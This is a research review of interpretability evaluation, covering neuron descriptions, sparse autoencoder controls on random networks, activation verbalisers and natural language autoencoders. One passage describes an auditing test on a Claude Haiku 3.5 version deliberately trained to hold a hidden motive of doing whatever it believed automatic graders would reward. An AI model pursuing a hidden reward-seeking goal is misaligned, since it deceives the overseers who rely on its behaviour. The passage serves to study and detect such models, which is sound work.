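The largest claims for agents come from Goodfire. In November 2026, Tigges and colleagues studied the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts language model. Each layer divides most of its neurons into groups called experts, and a component called the router sends each token to only a few experts. A neuron's activation in this model is the product of two numbers, so it can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive.

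To find out which activations matter, they first set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero on every pass through the model. The model's loss, which measures how wrong its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%. Neurons had most of their influence when their activations were above the 97th percentile of their range or below the 3rd. The study's claims about descriptions mainly concern these strong activations.

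Next, Tigges and colleagues traced how earlier neurons drive each neuron and how later neurons use its output. They grouped the results into modes, the distinct roles a neuron plays in the network. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. This approach classifies a neuron by its role and treats the similarity of the texts that activate it as secondary, so a neuron that fires on two apparently unrelated topics can still count as having one role. They accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

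Research agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote English descriptions of them. A judge model used each description to predict where the neuron would fire, simulate its activations and write new text that would activate it.

#### The three tests

The judge could distinguish text on which a neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is a version of detection, and using random text makes it easier for broad descriptions to score well. The accuracy is also weak evidence of how reliable the description would be in a search. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is right 95% of the time about both kinds of passage. In 100,000 passages, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag almost 5,000, so only about 2% of the flagged passages would activate the neuron.

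Simulation is more demanding. Switching a neuron off damages the model's predictions, and putting simulated activations in its place should repair some of the damage. The share recovered is

$$\frac{L_{\text{off}} - L_{\text{sim}}}{L_{\text{off}} - L_{\text{ceiling}}},$$

where $L_{\text{off}}$ is the loss with the neuron switched off, $L_{\text{sim}}$ is the loss with simulated activations, and $L_{\text{ceiling}}$ is the loss after the best repair that the test allows. The result was 73% for strong activations. The share of the total damage is lower if the ceiling is below full repair. For example, if switching a neuron off did 10 units of damage and the best possible repair removed 8, then 73% would mean removing about 5.8.

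This measure depends on the size of the predicted activations, unlike a correlation, and gives most weight to the tokens on which the neuron affects the output. The simulator has to predict the neuron's activation on each token, so a description that only gives the right topic should score poorly. But like the original simulation score, the measure does not test whether the description names the neuron's role.

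In the last test, the judge wrote text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Lee and colleagues, by comparison, searched about 3.8 million tokens for their top excerpts. A judge working from a description that missed what drives a neuron would be unlikely to write such text, unless it could try many versions and keep the best. As with FADE's clarity score, success on this test doesn't show that the description is complete.

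The study also includes random-direction baselines in its analysis of neurons' roles. These matter because Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators found random directions in BERT just as meaningful as neurons. If random directions also had few modes, having few modes would not be a reason to study neurons in particular. The 95% and 73% figures come from comparisons with random text and with the best possible repair, so they don't show how much better neurons are than random directions.

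Independent work supports the choice of neurons as units. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, and used neurons to trace how a model arrives at its outputs. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons' contributions to the output keep roughly the same meaning across most layers. Neither study tested whether the agents' descriptions are accurate.

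#### Two replies

Goodfire's work drew at least two replies on LessWrong within three weeks. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts the results are based on. A description that works on ordinary text may fail on unusual text, where people most need to predict what a model will do. testingthewaters suggests testing on patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, random strings of words, system prompts and attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and proposes that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt alone does.

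The other reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), repeats the sparsity measurement on 23 open models. Tigges and colleagues had left the shared expert, which processes every token, untouched. Counting its neurons raises the share of active neurons their rule keeps from 7.8% to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers this to 12% for the same 2.9% rise in loss, which is still sparse, but less so than 7.8%.

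Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but more neurons in total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even with a perfect description of every neuron, a person would have to read far too many to understand one prediction.

inneratom-ai also found that the router can make neurons look more selective than they are. If a router sends mostly code to one expert, that expert's neurons will seem to specialise in code because they hardly ever receive anything else. In two mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when a simple clustering method sorted the tokens instead of the router. inneratom-ai has not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is, so the effect may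 be smaller there.

### From 1.7% to 90%

In October 2026, a month before that study, Cammarata published rough estimates for another model, Qwen3-32B. He divided each neuron into two poles, one for its positive activations and one for its negative activations. About 90% of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood. He contrasted this with OpenAI's 2023 project, which found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

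The two percentages measure different things. The older one comes from a project that judged descriptions mainly by how well they predicted activations. The newer one is the share of poles that seemed to have one main function, which a pole can have even if nobody can predict its activations accurately. The older figure also depends heavily on the cutoff score. If it refers to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, 1.7% is about 5,200 neurons, but only about 1,700 had descriptions that scored at least 0.8.

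Counting each neuron's positive and negative poles separately also makes the newer figure higher than it would be for whole neurons. A neuron that does one job when positive and an unrelated one when negative counts as two poles with one job each. If the two poles of a neuron were independent, a 90% rate for poles would mean both were clear in 81% of neurons, and many of those neurons could still have two jobs. OpenAI's code set negative activations to zero, so its results cover only the positive pole.

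Cammarata says the exact number depends on how weak an activation one includes and what one counts as "one thing". His Titanic neuron, for example, seemed to have unrelated functions until a closer look showed that it was often detecting that "boat" would come next. The tool had missed this because it examined only earlier text. Such corrections are reasonable, but someone who expects each neuron to do one thing may look longer for a common theme than someone who doesn't.

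Almost everything else changed between the two projects as well.

| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Target model | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
| Explainer | GPT-4, without experiments | Researchers, and agents that run experiments |
| Evidence | Five top excerpts per neuron | Activations, connections to other neurons, effects of interventions |
| Range covered | All positive activations, including weak ones | Mainly strong activations of either sign |
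| Test | Correlation with true activations | Number of jobs; detection, simulation and written inputs |

The target model's larger size does not seem to explain the higher scores. According to Atkinson and Feucht, OpenAI's scores fell sharply as the target model grew, so the 2023 procedure would probably have produced even lower scores for a model of Qwen's size than for GPT-2 XL. A different architecture may have helped. Cammarata changed InceptionV1's design but not its size or training data, and the share of easily interpretable neurons in its last layer rose from almost none to 99 or 100%. When he retrained the original design, the deep layers were still messy, so better tools can't explain the whole difference. This is the clearest evidence about any single cause, but it comes from an image network and relies on his judgement of what is interpretable.

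In OpenAI's tests, scores rose only slowly as explainers got larger, and later swaps between one-shot explainers changed average scores little. Goodfire's summary of its results includes no score for a one-shot explainer on the same Qwen neurons under the same tests, so the 95% and 73% figures can't be credited to the agents. Some of the progress also came before agents. The one-shot descriptions by Choi and colleagues averaged 0.38 on Llama neurons, even with a simulator that had no special training, compared with 0.16 for GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons. The two results also differ in target model, number of attempts and test texts.

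New evidence can change the description of an individual neuron. In Cammarata's account, the description of the cat-and-car neuron changed to "V detector", although the network stayed the same. But researchers chose which examples to discuss, so such examples can't show how much the average fit of descriptions would improve with better evidence.

Leaving out weak activations makes a neuron easier to describe, and Cammarata says that including them mainly adds related meanings. In the samples he examined more closely, looking at strong activations, he found that about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. Not being an arbitrary mixture is a looser standard than having one main job, so the difference between this figure and the 90% for neurons with one main job does not measure the effect of leaving out weak activations.

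The tests also differ, and the same description can score much higher on detection than on correlation, so the 95% isn't directly comparable with a simulation score from 2023.

The change in what researchers count probably explains much of the jump from 1.7% to 90%. It is unlikely to explain the whole jump, because most of the 2023 descriptions were too poor to support a token-by-token simulation that repairs 73% of the restorable damage. Because OpenAI published its descriptions, a team could measure the agents' contribution by having current agents describe the same GPT-2 XL neurons and scoring both sets of descriptions with one simulator on the same text. Running the 2023 procedure on Qwen3-32B would show how much of the jump depends on the target model. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test Cammarata's 90% estimate.

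## Tests on random and untrained networks

Researchers usually compare a description's score with the scores from guessing and from shuffled descriptions. A description that beats these baselines contains some information about when a feature fires, but that information may have nothing to do with what the network learned. To check this, researchers can run the whole procedure on a network with random weights, which can't contain a learned concept of weekdays or legal documents. If descriptions of its features score as well as descriptions of a trained network's features, a high score alone can't show that anyone has found learned concepts.

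### Randomising the network

Heap and colleagues ran the control on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three randomised versions. The first had the model's initial weights from before training. The second had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, matrix by matrix. The third was the same as the second but kept the trained token embeddings. They also included a control that should fail, which kept the trained weights but gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector, so the model could not recognise words.

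The researchers trained separate SAEs on each version, with 32 features active at a time. Llama-3.1-70B then described 100 randomly chosen features per SAE and scored the descriptions by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance.

Heap and colleagues also give details of 16 features for each version of this model, two from each of eight layers. The table gives averages over those features. Token entropy is 0 if a feature fires on a single token and rises as its activation spreads over more tokens.

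| Version | Fuzzing AUC, layers 0–12 | Fuzzing AUC, layers 16–28 | Token entropy, layers 0–12 | Token entropy, layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Weights from before training | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Random, trained embeddings kept | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Random throughout | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Control | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

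Each number is an average over only eight features, so small differences mean little. But the difference in entropy is large and matches the full results, in which entropy rose with depth in the trained model but not in the randomised ones. A feature in layer 24 of the fully random model fires only on "vegetables", and its description, which names the word, scores 0.96. A feature in layer 20 of the trained model fires on parts of surnames such as Jolie and Dunham, and its description scores 0.90. The scores don't reflect that the second feature is more interesting.

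Scores do differ between trained and random networks in some settings. Randomised versions of the smallest Pythia models scored relatively poorly, and Bricken and colleagues found a clear difference in one-layer models in 2023. In chess models, SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs because a useful concept such as a knight fork need not be rare in the data, whereas most concepts in language are rare.

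### Randomising the autoencoder

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the network trained and made part of the SAE random instead. In one version, the decoder kept its random starting directions throughout training. In another, the encoder, which computes how active each feature is, kept its random weights, and training changed only the decoder and the activation threshold. A third, "soft-frozen" version let the decoder's directions change but kept their cosine similarity to their random starting directions at 0.8 or above.

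GPT-4o-mini described 200 features from each SAE on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, then judged which of 100 texts activated each feature. Its accuracy averaged 0.90 for an ordinary SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. The soft-frozen SAE also did as well as the ordinary one in a test of editing facts (0.73 against 0.72), but did worse in a test of finding a single feature that identifies a concept (0.66 against 0.72). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that such scores aren't enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

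The soft-frozen directions are less random than they sound. If $r$ is the starting direction, the SAE can learn

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u,$$

where $u$ is any direction at right angles to $r$. The result has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with $u$. In this layer's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so training can still move a feature a long way towards something useful.

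The encoder also matters more than the decoder here, because it determines when a feature fires, which is what the descriptions try to capture. Both versions with a restricted decoder could still learn their encoders freely. The fairest test of whether random features get good descriptions is therefore the version with a random encoder, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7. This is more than one might expect from random weights, but far short of the ordinary SAE, whose features averaged 0.90.

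An experiment on artificial data supports the general warning more firmly. Korznikov and colleagues built activation vectors from 3,200 known features, some much more frequent than others. Three of the four SAE designs they tested recovered only 7 to 9% of these features, although they accounted for 71% of the variance. An explainer could describe quite accurately when such an SAE's features fire and still miss most of the features that produced the data.

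### Why random networks score well

The descriptions in Heap and colleagues' control scored no better than guessing, which is evidence against one possible explanation, that an explainer finds a pattern in anything. The explainer does always write a description, but it can be very broad. For one control feature, it began "Prepositions and articles, occasionally conjunctions", which could apply to almost any English sentence.

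Ordinary neurons can also score badly. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to describe and score 100 random neurons from each of several small models. Neurons in a model that allowed only a few to be active at once averaged 0.866, while neurons in three models without this limit averaged 0.565 to 0.667. If the explainer could find a convincing pattern in anything, the neurons in those three models would have scored higher.

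A better explanation is that the text has structure of its own, which a random network passes on. Even a random embedding gives "vegetables" the same vector every time, and random layers change that vector without necessarily hiding which word it came from. Heap and colleagues show why with a simple case. Suppose that an activation vector is a sum of a few directions plus noise, $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and most entries of $z$ are zero. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

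$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon .$$

Multiplying by $W$ changes the directions, but the vector is still a sum of a few of them, and the same entries of $z$ are non-zero. An SAE trained on $Wx$ can therefore look for the same kind of structure as before.

The control supports this explanation, because it removes the consistent link between words and vectors but keeps the trained weights, and the scores fall to chance. The low token entropy in the random networks is also consistent with the explanation. Random layers may add some structure too. When Heap and colleagues passed unstructured noise through a small random network, SAEs could represent the output more sparsely than the input. The researchers leave open which effect matters more in language models.

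On this account, a description such as "vegetables" is faithful, but it describes the input text rather than anything the network learned. The scores are equal, even though the trained network's later features are clearly different, because the scoring method gives as much credit for naming one word as for identifying something more abstract. Other evidence also suggests that the scores are too coarse. Zhang and Wang note that it is hard to find significant differences between SAE designs with these scores, and *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that standard interpretability measures for SAEs on image models did not correlate with one another.

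A fuzzing score can also be high when the description is plainly wrong. In the fully random model, the description "Polite expressions of gratitude" scored 0.946 for one feature. All five of the feature's printed examples contain the letters "cou", in words such as "couple" and the French "Parcourez", and none expresses gratitude. The feature may fire on thanks elsewhere, but the scorer seems unlikely to have recognised these examples from the description. If it saw several at once, it might have relied on the same letters being marked in each, much as Chen's counting rule used the marks without the description.

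The results for random networks therefore seem to come mainly from structure in the text and from a score that doesn't distinguish simple features from abstract ones. These results are for SAE features, and single neurons may behave differently. An SAE is trained to find directions that respond to few inputs, so it can pick out a word's vector whatever direction it points in. A neuron in a random network has an arbitrary direction that probably mixes many words, so its description might well score worse than a trained neuron's.

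### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found places in its brain whose signals seemed to predict the emotional content of the pictures. Testing many places at once produces some matches by chance, and the analysis had not corrected for this.

Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that research on neural networks has a similar problem, and that correcting for luck won't always solve it. A result can be far better than guessing and still be no better than what the same method finds in a random network. They propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, a simple model that someone fits to limited data from the network. Researchers should state which questions the explanation has to answer, what kinds of explanation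 they allow, and how they measure errors. The quality of an explanation $e$ is then its average error,

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[D(\text{network's answer to } q,\; \text{answer predicted by } e)\big],$$

where $q$ is a question drawn from the stated range and $D$ measures the error. For a neuron description, each question could be how strongly the neuron fires on a given token of web text, and the allowed explanations could be English phrases of up to 20 words.

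The next step is to compare the result with alternatives. If $B$ randomised networks go through the same procedure, and $k$ of them score at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}.$$

Suppose a trained network's descriptions score 0.85 on average, and 60 of 100 randomised networks score at least as high. Then $\hat p = 61/101 \approx 0.60$, so the score gives no reason to think that training made a difference. Twenty randomised networks are enough for $\hat p$ to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05, since its lowest possible value is then 1/21.

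Méloux and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that read a property from a network's activations, on BERT and on 100 randomised copies of it. Probes for whether a film review was positive did better than guessing at every layer of BERT, but at no layer did they do significantly better than the probes on the randomised copies. For parts of speech, only the probes on BERT's middle layers did significantly better. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already in the token embeddings and is still there after passing through random layers. A finding can therefore be true even if it fails this test.

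Researchers can also randomise only part of the network. Keeping the trained embeddings shows what the later layers add, and comparing with a partly trained copy shows what the rest of training adds. For neuron descriptions, a random rotation of a layer's activations would be especially useful, because it keeps all the information in the layer but replaces each neuron with a random mixture of neurons. This would serve the same purpose as Goodfire's random-direction baselines.

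Any weakness in the score also affects the test. The largest Pythia model would probably fail with fuzzing scores, but its later layers might well pass with token entropy. Passing also would not single out one description, because two can fit equally well, as "the word Monday" and "days of the week after the word 'on'" did for the weekday neuron. Méloux and colleagues consider this kind of ambiguity the deeper problem, and would have researchers report both descriptions until they can distinguish them with further questions.

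### Scoring a feature without a description

The results of all these comparisons depend on both the feature and the explainer's description of it. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) do without the description. They consider a feature interpretable if someone who has seen texts that activate it can tell which other texts will, even if that person can't put the pattern into words.

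The main method is an intruder test. A judge, either a person or a language model, sees five short texts, four of which activate the feature. The fifth is the intruder, which activates other features but not this one. Highlighting marks the active tokens in the four texts and random tokens in the intruder. All four activating texts come from the same tenth of the feature's activation range, so the test can cover weak activations as well as strong ones. The score is how often the judge finds the intruder, and guessing would give 20%.

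Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 SAE features from SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters. They found the intruder 65% of the time, and 78% when the texts came from the strongest activations. They scored over 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on about one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores correlated with theirs at 0.84, although people generally scored higher than the model.

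The model's intruder scores correlated at 0.74 with fuzzing scores and 0.59 with detection scores. For the human intruder scores, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.50. So features that score well on the tests that use descriptions mostly also score well on the intruder test, which doesn't use them, though 56 features are too few to estimate these correlations precisely. The exceptions may be the most useful cases. If a feature scores well on the intruder test but has a poor description, it has a pattern that a reader can see but that the explainer missed or failed to express.

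A method that takes less compute replaces the large language model with a small model that turns the texts into vectors. It then checks whether an activating text is closer, on average, to other activating texts than to non-activating ones. The results were mostly close to chance, and their correlation with the human intruder scores was only 0.48. The small model probably couldn't use the highlighting, so it compared whole texts and largely ignored the tokens that activated the feature.

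Paulo and Belrose did not test random networks. The "vegetables" feature would presumably do very well on the intruder test, since four of the texts would have that word highlighted and the fifth would not. Leaving out the description removes the explainer's mistakes from the score, but a judge would still spot the intruder more easily for a feature that fires on one word than for an abstract one.

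## Models that translate activations directly into text

Most explainers read texts on which a neuron or feature fires. A verbaliser instead takes the activation vector that a layer of the target model produces on a token and describes it in English. Belinda Li's team applied this method to the directions of single SAE features, but most verbalisers work on a layer's whole activation vector, which combines everything the layer represents at that token. The resulting description covers the layer's activity at one point in one text, not what a neuron does in general.

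Suppose the target model has just processed "The shop shuts on Monday", and the verbaliser describes the activation as "a weekday, in a sentence about opening hours". The activation may well contain information about opening hours. But the verbaliser could produce the same description from an activation that contains only the weekday, because weekdays and shop hours often appear together in its training text.

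### Putting a vector into a prompt

A language model represents each token as a vector, and each layer in turn modifies these vectors. An experimenter can replace one of them with a vector from elsewhere and let the model continue running. Patchscopes, a 2024 method, does this without any training. The experimenter runs the target model on a text and copies its activation at the last token. The verbaliser, often the same model, then processes a prompt such as "The name of the city is" with the copied vector in place of one of its own. If it handles the vector as it would its own activations, its answer should reflect what the vector contains. If the two models come from different families, the experimenter must first map the vector into the verbaliser's coordinates.

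LatentQA adds a training step. It gives the target model instructions, such as to talk like a pirate, and records the model's activations during a conversation. It then fine-tunes the verbaliser to answer questions about the target model's behaviour from the activations of many tokens at once.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, widened the training so that a verbaliser could answer almost any question about an activation. The prompt for an activation oracle contains the layer number, a placeholder token for each activation vector, and a question, such as whether the text is positive. After an early layer, the method adds the target's vector $v_i$ to the oracle's own activation $h_i$ at the placeholder:

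$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i\rVert\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}.$$

This rescales $v_i$ to the length of $h_i$, so that vectors from any layer have a size the oracle can handle. The oracle therefore receives the activation's direction but not its length. The training set has about a million examples, including LatentQA-style questions, yes-or-no classification, and a task in which the oracle predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations. The prediction task needs no human answers, so researchers can generate as many examples as they like.

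An oracle answers in plain sentences that don't show how certain it is, as *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) points out, and it often answers when it has little evidence. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, list hallucination and vagueness among the method's problems. They changed the training in four ways and got only marginal gains in capability. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation represents from what an oracle can put into words, so an oracle's failure to mention a concept is weak evidence that the activation doesn't represent it.

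### Answers that need no activations

A verbaliser can answer correctly without revealing anything about the target model. If the input mentions the United States and the question is about that country's currency, the activations only have to convey "United States", and the verbaliser can supply "dollar" from its own knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, call information privileged if it is accessible from a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. They suspected that verbalisers could pass the usual tests without any privileged information.

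The test used six sets of facts from earlier work, such as countries and their currencies or athletes and their sports. An answer counted as correct if the right word appeared in its first 20 tokens. For comparison, the same language model received the input text and the question but no activations.

| Method | Llama | Ministral |
|---|---|---|
| Verbaliser trained on LatentQA | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
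| Same model, input text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The text-only model matched the trained verbaliser for Llama and beat it for Ministral. The Llama verbaliser did better on athletes' sports (0.84 against 0.76) but worse on foods' countries of origin (0.45 against 0.58). Patchscopes came last, even though the scoring favoured it by allowing one attempt for each layer of the verbaliser and requiring only one to be correct.

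Millicent Li and colleagues tested whether a verbaliser could work by recovering the input text, since equal scores don't prove that it does. They trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from the target's activations, then put the questions to an ordinary Llama model that saw only the reconstruction. The Llama model also averaged 0.64, so the activations preserve enough of the input for a verbaliser to do well on these tests without extracting anything else.

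#### Facts that only one model has learned

The team tested whether a verbaliser reports the target model's knowledge or its own. They invented people, each with a country of origin and five favourites, such as a food and a board game, and fine-tuned only the target model on their biographies. The verbaliser then had to answer questions about these people from the target's activations.

In the first version, the attributes fitted the names, and the trained Llama verbaliser gave the right country 72% of the time. A model that saw only the text was right 36% of the time, though its longer answers put it at a disadvantage. The researchers then shuffled the attributes among the people and trained a new target model on the result. Accuracy on countries fell to 3%. The verbaliser's answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones the target had learned, so it was apparently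 guessing from the names.

The last version used made-up names and attributes, so nobody could guess them. The table gives averages over the six attributes.

| Models trained on the invented facts | Trained verbaliser | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Target and verbaliser | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Verbaliser only | 0.27 | 0.37 |

The last row is the strongest evidence that the verbaliser adds information of its own. These people did not appear in the target's training data, so a verbaliser that reported only information from the target would have scored zero. Some of the correct answers may be lucky guesses from a short list of foods or games, but that list appears only in the verbaliser's training data.

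The first row is less conclusive because even a simple classifier that the team trained directly on the target's activations averaged only 0.25. The facts may be hard for any method to find in those activations.

Other experiments show that verbalisers do sometimes convey privileged information. Karvonen and colleagues made their own version of the shuffled data and tested oracles on fine-tuned models that the oracles had not been trained on. On open models, the oracles answered about 14% of the questions correctly, compared with 5% for an untrained verbaliser. On Claude Haiku 3.5, they answered 35% correctly. Karvonen and colleagues also tested an oracle on 20 models that give hints about a secret word but never state it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time from prompts that did not contain it, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

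In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, which should cancel most of what comes from the input text. A verbaliser that received only the difference recovered the secret word for most of the models. It could not have read the word in the input, and it had not been trained on the secrets. Verbalisers can therefore report something that only the target has learned, but their text looks the same when they fill in an answer from their own knowledge.

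### The natural language autoencoder

Oracles need training questions with known answers, but nobody knows the answers for most of what an activation contains. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) presented a method that doesn't need such questions. Sviatoslav Chalnev had independently arrived at a closely related design. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. The verbaliser writes a text from an activation, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. The smaller the error, the better the text counts as a description.

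Both models start as copies of the target. The verbaliser gets a fixed prompt that asks for a description of a vector, with the activation $h$ in the place of one token, and writes four or five short passages $z$. The reconstructor is a copy of the target that stops at the layer the activation came from. It reads $z$ inside another fixed prompt, and a learned linear map plus a constant turns its activation at the last token into the reconstruction $R(z)$. Training minimises the average squared error,

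$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2 ,$$

where the average is over activations from a large body of text and over the texts that the verbaliser writes for them. All activations are first scaled to length 1.

The reconstructor learns from this error by ordinary regression, with the text as input and the true activation as the target. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, because its output is a sequence of words, which can't change by tiny amounts. In the version for open models, the verbaliser writes several texts for the same activation, the reconstructor reconstructs the activation from each, and training makes the texts with smaller errors more likely. A penalty keeps the verbaliser's wording close to what it was before this stage.

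Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the autoencoder's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The NLAs for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

#### The warm start

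The verbaliser and the reconstructor start as exact copies of the target, and neither can do its job at first. The verbaliser writes nonsense because it has not been trained on inputs in which a middle-layer activation replaces a word. The team therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read text snippets that broke off at random points and list the features a language model would most likely use to predict what comes next. The verbaliser then learned to write these lists from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the lists. This training alone gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

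The summaries are Opus 4.5's guesses about what another model might be representing, made without access to its activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and accept that this introduces unknown biases. The summaries' style, short paragraphs with bold headings, persists through the rest of training. Some of their content may persist too, and any that does is by definition an explainer artefact. Later training favours removing this content only if other words in its place would reduce the error.

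The loss does not require the text to be readable or even related to the activation's content. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs produced garbled text while the FVE went up. The readable English comes from the warm start and the penalty.

### What the descriptions can do

The two models could develop a private code in which words no longer have their usual meanings. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the descriptions before passing them to the reconstructor. Translating them into French, paraphrasing them or shuffling their paragraphs lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Condensing them to two or three sentences lowered it more, as expected when information is removed. The reconstructor must therefore rely largely on the meaning of the text and not on its exact wording. However, this test cannot show that the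 descriptions are true of the activation, because a false description keeps its meaning when translated or paraphrased.

The second piece of evidence comes from editing the text. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and usually ended the second with "rabbit". At the end of the first line, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference $\Delta$ between the two reconstructions to the real activation:

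$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}.$$

When $\alpha$ was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. However, the intervention worked only about half the time, and some endings were garbled. The edited text contained "mouse", so the vector might simply have promoted that word.

A second experiment avoids this problem. The prompt asked for an odd number, but the system prompt stated that even numbers earned a reward, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. The researchers replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when steered with a random vector, although the edit did not mention numbers. This is better evidence that the text captures something the model uses. However, the behaviour changes with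 small details of the prompt, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

NLAs have also helped in audits. In one test, an auditing agent had to find the single hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Researchers had trained the model to do whatever it believed the automatic graders used in training would reward. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an agent without access to the training data found the motive in 12 to 15% of attempts with an NLA, and in under 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools.

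This does not quite show that the NLA read the motive from the activations, because the motive could have come from the NLA's own weights. Its two halves started as copies of the audited model, so they inherited whatever that model had learned about the graders. Millicent Li's experiments show how easily a verbaliser reports what its own weights contain. The source may not matter to an auditor, because the knowledge came from the audited model either way, but it would matter if the verbaliser had different training from the audited model.

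In ordinary debugging, the benefit is harder to measure. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, which led researchers to faulty training data that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked at this case study and the three others of the same kind in *Would this change your answer?*. In all four, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. The NLA may still have saved time by making one guess stand out.

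### False details

NLA descriptions often contain errors. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call such errors confabulations. To study them, they had a model split descriptions into claims and check each claim against the input. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were still related to the subject. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. The team therefore reads NLA descriptions for recurring themes and distrusts single details.

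Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured confabulation in four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. A judge model compared each claim in a description with the source text and marked it as supported, contradicted or unsupported. The judge also had to choose the text's true continuation from ten candidates, using only the description.

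| Target model | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Continuation identified |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 99.0% |

A description can thus be mostly false and still contain enough to distinguish one text from nine others. The percentages in the middle column may underrate the descriptions somewhat. NLA descriptions often state what should come next, and a correct statement about the model's expectation could count as unsupported because the source text hasn't reached that point. This doesn't explain the invented names, though. One source gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave the names Kristopher Ellis and Tracy Ellzell.

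Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Lek and colleagues trained NLAs for three open models with the same recipe and found that the rate rose. FVE correlated with an index that combines unsupported claims and bad writing (correlations between 0.78 and 0.96).

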